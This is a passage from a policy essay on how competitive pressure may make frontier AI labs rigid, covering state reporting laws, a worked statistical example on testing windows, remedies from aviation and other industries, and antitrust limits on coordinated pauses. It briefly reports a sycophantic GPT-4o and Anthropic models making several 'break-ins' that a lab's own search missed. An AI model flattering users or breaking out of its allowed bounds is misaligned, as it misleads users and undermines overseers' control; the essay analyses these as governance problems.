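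SB 53 also affects what reaches a lab's leaders. Large developers must let staff who handle the most serious risks report concerns anonymously, give each person who does so a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These records would be an excellent source for the sign on recorded dissent, but only for grave concerns. They would not have covered the testers who thought the sycophantic GPT-4o felt slightly off. To qualify, an employee has to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

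Researchers can't get most of this information. Labs send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the state's public records law exempts these summaries. Starting in 2027, the state attorney general will publish anonymous yearly totals of the employee reports that reach the state. These totals probably won't show whether reports from one lab stopped after a rival's launch.

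New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, describes the frameworks and release reports required by New York and California as identical. The wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. More usefully for measuring rigidity, a new state office in New York may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which could include testing windows.

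Fines are unlikely to be the main reason for accurate reporting. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to creating, following and updating a safety framework, sending the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before it goes on the European market, and reporting serious incidents. METR's outline (2025) of a framework that follows the code has sections on resources, risk culture, record keeping and a log of changes, which correspond to several of the signs in the table. But the AI Office must keep confidential information secret, so outsiders will see only part of what companies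 submit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request information, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission could use that power to ask for testing dates.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a lab has released twelve models. Six came out within 30 days of a rival's gain and had testing windows of 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 14 days. The other six had windows of 12, 14, 18, 20, 24 and 30 days. The median window is 9 days for the first group and 19 for the second, and the means are about 9.3 and 19.7.

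A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. If a rival's gain makes no difference to testing, the six releases that followed one could have been any six of the twelve, which allows 924 choices. The windows of the actual six add up to 56 days, and only five choices give a total that low. One totals 54 (5, 7, 8, 10 and both 12s), and four total 56 (5, 7, 8 and 10 with either of the 12s and either of the 14s). The probability of a total of 56 or less by chance is 5/924, or about 0.005. The test is one-sided because the prediction is that windows get shorter.

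A general decline in testing time could produce the same result, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the lab may have automated its tests, shortening every testing window over two years. If rivals also overtook the lab more often in the second year, most releases that followed a rival's gain would come from that year. Their windows would be short even if the lab had ignored its rivals.

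To check, a researcher can compare releases only with others from the same year. The result depends on when the twelve releases happened. Here are two possibilities:

| | First year | Second year | Probability when comparing within years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline explains most of the gap | After a rival's gain: none. Others: 18, 20, 24, 30 | After a rival's gain: 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14. Others: 12, 14 | 5/28, about 0.18 |
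| Gap remains within each year | After a rival's gain: 12, 14. Others: 18, 20, 24, 30 | After a rival's gain: 5, 7, 8, 10. Others: 12, 14 | 1/225, about 0.004 |

In the top row, the first year offers no comparison, so only the second counts. There are 28 ways to choose which two of its eight releases did not follow a rival's gain, and five of them give a gap at least as large as the real one, so a gap this large would occur by chance almost one time in five. In the bottom row, testing time falls just as sharply from one year to the next, but the releases that followed a rival's gain have the shortest testing windows within each year. Only one of the 225 possible arrangements produces this pattern.

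Comparing within years doesn't remove every problem. Small updates need less testing and come out more often, so a lab may happen to release several of them soon after a rival's launch. Researchers should therefore compare models of similar importance and check whether windows at other labs shortened at the same time. With three releases in each group, even the most extreme result has a 1/20 probability of occurring by chance, so a lab that releases a major model twice a year would need at least three years of releases to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

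Even a gap that survived all these checks would fit a calculated race as well as rigidity.

### What would count against rigidity

Suppose a rival overtakes a lab whose staff blame an outside cause and expect to catch up. The 1981 article predicts that they will close ranks. Suppose instead that decision-makers answer safety reports as quickly as before, and objections still reach them and sometimes delay a release. The same people can still veto a launch, and the lab keeps adding tests for its models' new abilities. If this happened after several gains by rivals, threat rigidity would describe the lab poorly, even if its testing windows had become shorter. Shorter windows with no other change would point to a calculated race.

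Before looking at the other signs, researchers would have to record whom the staff blame and whether the staff expect to catch up, so that nobody can pick the convenient answer afterwards. It would also help to publish in advance how large a change would count as evidence, because with ten signs, one or two will probably move in the predicted direction by chance.

A lab that knows what outsiders are measuring can improve the numbers without improving its decisions. It could lengthen the testing window by giving evaluators an early checkpoint that differs from the released model. It could also add a dozen trivial tests to a system card, keep a safety officer whose veto nobody expects to be used, or count ordinary debugging as computing power spent on safety. Managers can do this without intending to deceive anyone. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an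 independent panel found that the company had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

Checking what is behind each number makes this harder. A testing window should count only if the evaluators had the released version or one very close to it. Researchers could ask whether any result from a new test has ever changed a decision, and whether people who objected received a reasoned answer. Evaluators who work inside a lab could also pick a few past releases at random and trace what happened to each warning.

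AI has made it easier to produce documents just for show. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that time pressure and AI-generated paperwork can leave a lab with a system card that nobody responsible properly understands. They propose assessing whether the person making the decision can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it, revise it, and list what they don't understand about it. An executive who had seen only that a test was passed would probably do badly on this assessment.

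The method includes a place to record "felt unease", which OpenAI's testers could have used for a doubt they couldn't explain. Barrett and colleagues have tried the method on a fictional robotics company and a published argument about AI risk, but they have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers, so it isn't known whether the tests can distinguish understanding from a well-rehearsed answer.

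## What keeps an organization under pressure open to bad news?

Some remedies for threat rigidity leave the pressure in place and try to limit the lost information, tighter control or reliance on routine that it causes. Others try to reduce the pressure, for example by slowing every competitor at once. Most of these remedies come from other industries. Frontier labs have tried a few, but no known study has compared a lab's decisions with and without them.

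| Remedy | What it targets | Use at frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Crew resource management | Restriction of information | Borrowed from aviation |
| Protected channels for dissent | Restriction of information | California law requires them, but there are no results yet |
| Stop-work authority | Constriction of control | OpenAI has a version |
| Deference to expertise | Constriction of control | Borrowed from aircraft carriers and similar organizations |
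| Separate units | Familiar routine | Borrowed from newspapers |
| Outside voices | Familiar routine and restriction of information | Anthropic has hosted evaluators |
| Advance commitments | The threat | Anthropic and OpenAI have tried them, with mixed results |
| Required outside testing | The threat | Borrowed from the regulation of aircraft and drugs |
| An agreement to slow together | The threat | Untried |

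### Helping a warning reach the top

Airlines developed crew resource management training after crashes in which the captain had not registered what the rest of the crew knew. In 1978, for example, a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. The training teaches captains to ask for information, and junior crew to state a concern plainly and repeat it if nobody responds.

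Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009) suggest in *Reexamining threat rigidity* that the training's principles can make crisis responses less rigid. They base this on synthesizing earlier theory and results, so it is more a reasonable proposal than a tested finding.

In 2001, Eduardo Salas and three colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had made flying safer.

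Accidents are too rare to show easily whether training prevents them. An airline with 200,000 flights a year and a typical 1980s accident rate would average about 3.4 accidents in five years. If training halved the risk, the average would fall to 1.7, but chance alone often produces a difference that large.

As well as applying lessons from aviation, a lab could run simulations, as pilots do in training. It could rehearse a release decision in which one junior engineer has an alarming result, and see whether the result reaches the person who decides.

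Protected channels help people who are afraid to speak up. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The reports have revealed many hazards, but because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show whether hazards are becoming more or less common.

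The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch needed a way to reach the officials in charge of it without going through the managers at Marshall. Confidentiality would have done little for them, because they argued openly on the call before the launch and lost. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a similar route, which six large AI companies accepted in an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. At each company, an internal team would check the safety controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and both would report to an independent committee of the board. This would make it harder for an executive to keep a bad result from the directors. However, the accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it only morally binding.

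### Letting junior staff stop the work

Research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, describes the opposite of constricted control. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who studied US aircraft carriers in the 1980s, reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called a related habit "deference to expertise". When trouble develops quickly, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank.

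This research has the opposite problem from accident investigations. The researchers chose organizations with excellent records and described their habits, but they don't show how many organizations with the same habits had disasters. Aircraft carriers also don't compete for customers, so delaying a landing doesn't lose them any business.

People may not use the authority they have on paper. In April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the right to stop work, but nobody used it when a pressure test gave strange readings. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. Stopping would have meant challenging senior colleagues who had an explanation for the readings.

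OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts from its monitors may be stronger because stopping is the default, so the person on call doesn't have to volunteer an objection. But the rule applies only when a monitor raises an alarm, so it would not help a researcher who thinks a launch date is too early.

### Bringing in people with other habits

Gilbert found that newspapers relaxed their print routines when they involved outsiders in deciding how to respond to digital media and put the digital venture in a separate unit. The lesson is plausible, but it comes from a few cases.

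At a lab, a separate unit could design tests for abilities that the old tests don't cover, and managers could judge it by what it finds rather than by whether a model ships on time. The analogy is imperfect because the newspapers' units sold a product, which gave the parent company a reason to keep them. A safety unit has no revenue of its own, and a lab can close it as easily as OpenAI closed its Superalignment team.

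Outsiders have a better record at labs. Anthropic found a fourth break-in by its models while preparing records for METR, after its own search had missed it. This is only one incident, but it shows how an outsider's request can lead a company to recheck work it thought was finished. Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill may be less useful when their findings threaten a release.

### Why promises made alone are hard to keep

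A lab can decide in advance when it will stop, before a rival's success gives its leaders a reason to hurry. Keeping that commitment becomes hard when the lab would lose its position by doing so and its rivals have made no similar commitment.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

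Suppose a lab is ten weeks ahead. A six-week delay cuts its lead to four weeks, and a second puts it two weeks behind. If its leaders believe the new front-runner is less careful, they can conclude that keeping the promise would make the world less safe, though their rivals may also consider them less careful.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 2023 open letter that asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own general promise to pause.

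Labs are more likely to keep promises that require smaller sacrifices. According to Lotz, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before it uses the model for research on making future models more capable. That gives some unwelcome test results time to arrive before the next cycle begins, and the wait is short enough that a lab under pressure might keep to it.

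Amodei thinks a good practice can also spread without an agreement. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This "Race to the Top" probably works for practices that attract staff and take little money or time. It is less likely to work for a long pause, because a rival that keeps working gains more from the extra time than it loses in recruitment.

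### Making everyone take the test

A legal safety requirement makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because every lab has to meet it. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed such a requirement, modelled on aircraft regulation. Qualified third parties would test models above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wanted protections against political favouritism, because an official could use this power against a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

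His proposal would allow private testers with government authorization. New York's garages were also licensed private testers, and they passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, so the rules for choosing and paying evaluators matter a great deal.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI evaluations involve more judgment than measuring pollution does, but assigning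 evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund could have a similar effect.

### What antitrust law may forbid

Labs could agree to slow down together without waiting for a law, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification, usually including agreements to limit output. A promise among labs not to develop or release certain models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

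The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because the labs have made no agreement, but the risk is high if they sign a contract. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still restrict the others' output.

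Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, because they fall largely on people outside the market. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

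In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting his proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

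Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the employees' July letter about pacing. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They may struggle to prove an agreement, because public support for an idea isn't a contract. But the suit could still discourage labs from discussing anything more definite.

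### Guidance or an exemption

Felstead points out that regulators could issue guidance sooner than Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The guidance could explain which safety work is acceptable while leaving the authorities free to prosecute a sham. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

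The regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines would probably help most with shared tests and incident reports. They would help less with a joint pause, because federal guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general and would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

Felstead also suggests that Congress could amend an existing law on joint research. That law limits damages to the actual loss but excludes agreements that restrict output. The amendment would extend it to restrictions tied to a demonstrated danger, under a transparent and time-limited process. A law requiring labs to stop at a specified danger level would be simpler, because labs that obeyed it would not be conspiring.

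### Whom would a slowdown protect?

A joint slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead. They would continue to sell their best models, while a smaller company could no longer catch up by working faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for slower progress while his company was winning. Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration has described the labs' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

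Felstead accepts much of this and opposes any general exemption, but he replies that a narrow arrangement can include conditions that keep it from being used to hide ordinary collusion. For instance, an outside body could decide when a pause begins and ends, and the labs could keep competing on price and on models that pass the tests.

This answers the objection well if the arrangement is narrow. Amodei publicly asked for permission to hold certain conversations, but Law360 reports that AI companies have sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. An exemption that broad makes the suspicion much more reasonable, whatever the companies' motives.

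One way to protect smaller companies would be to limit only models more capable than any that exist today. These companies could then keep working until they reached the frontier, and the leaders would lose part of their advantage. But the leaders would have closer rivals when the limit ended, and so more reason to feel threatened.
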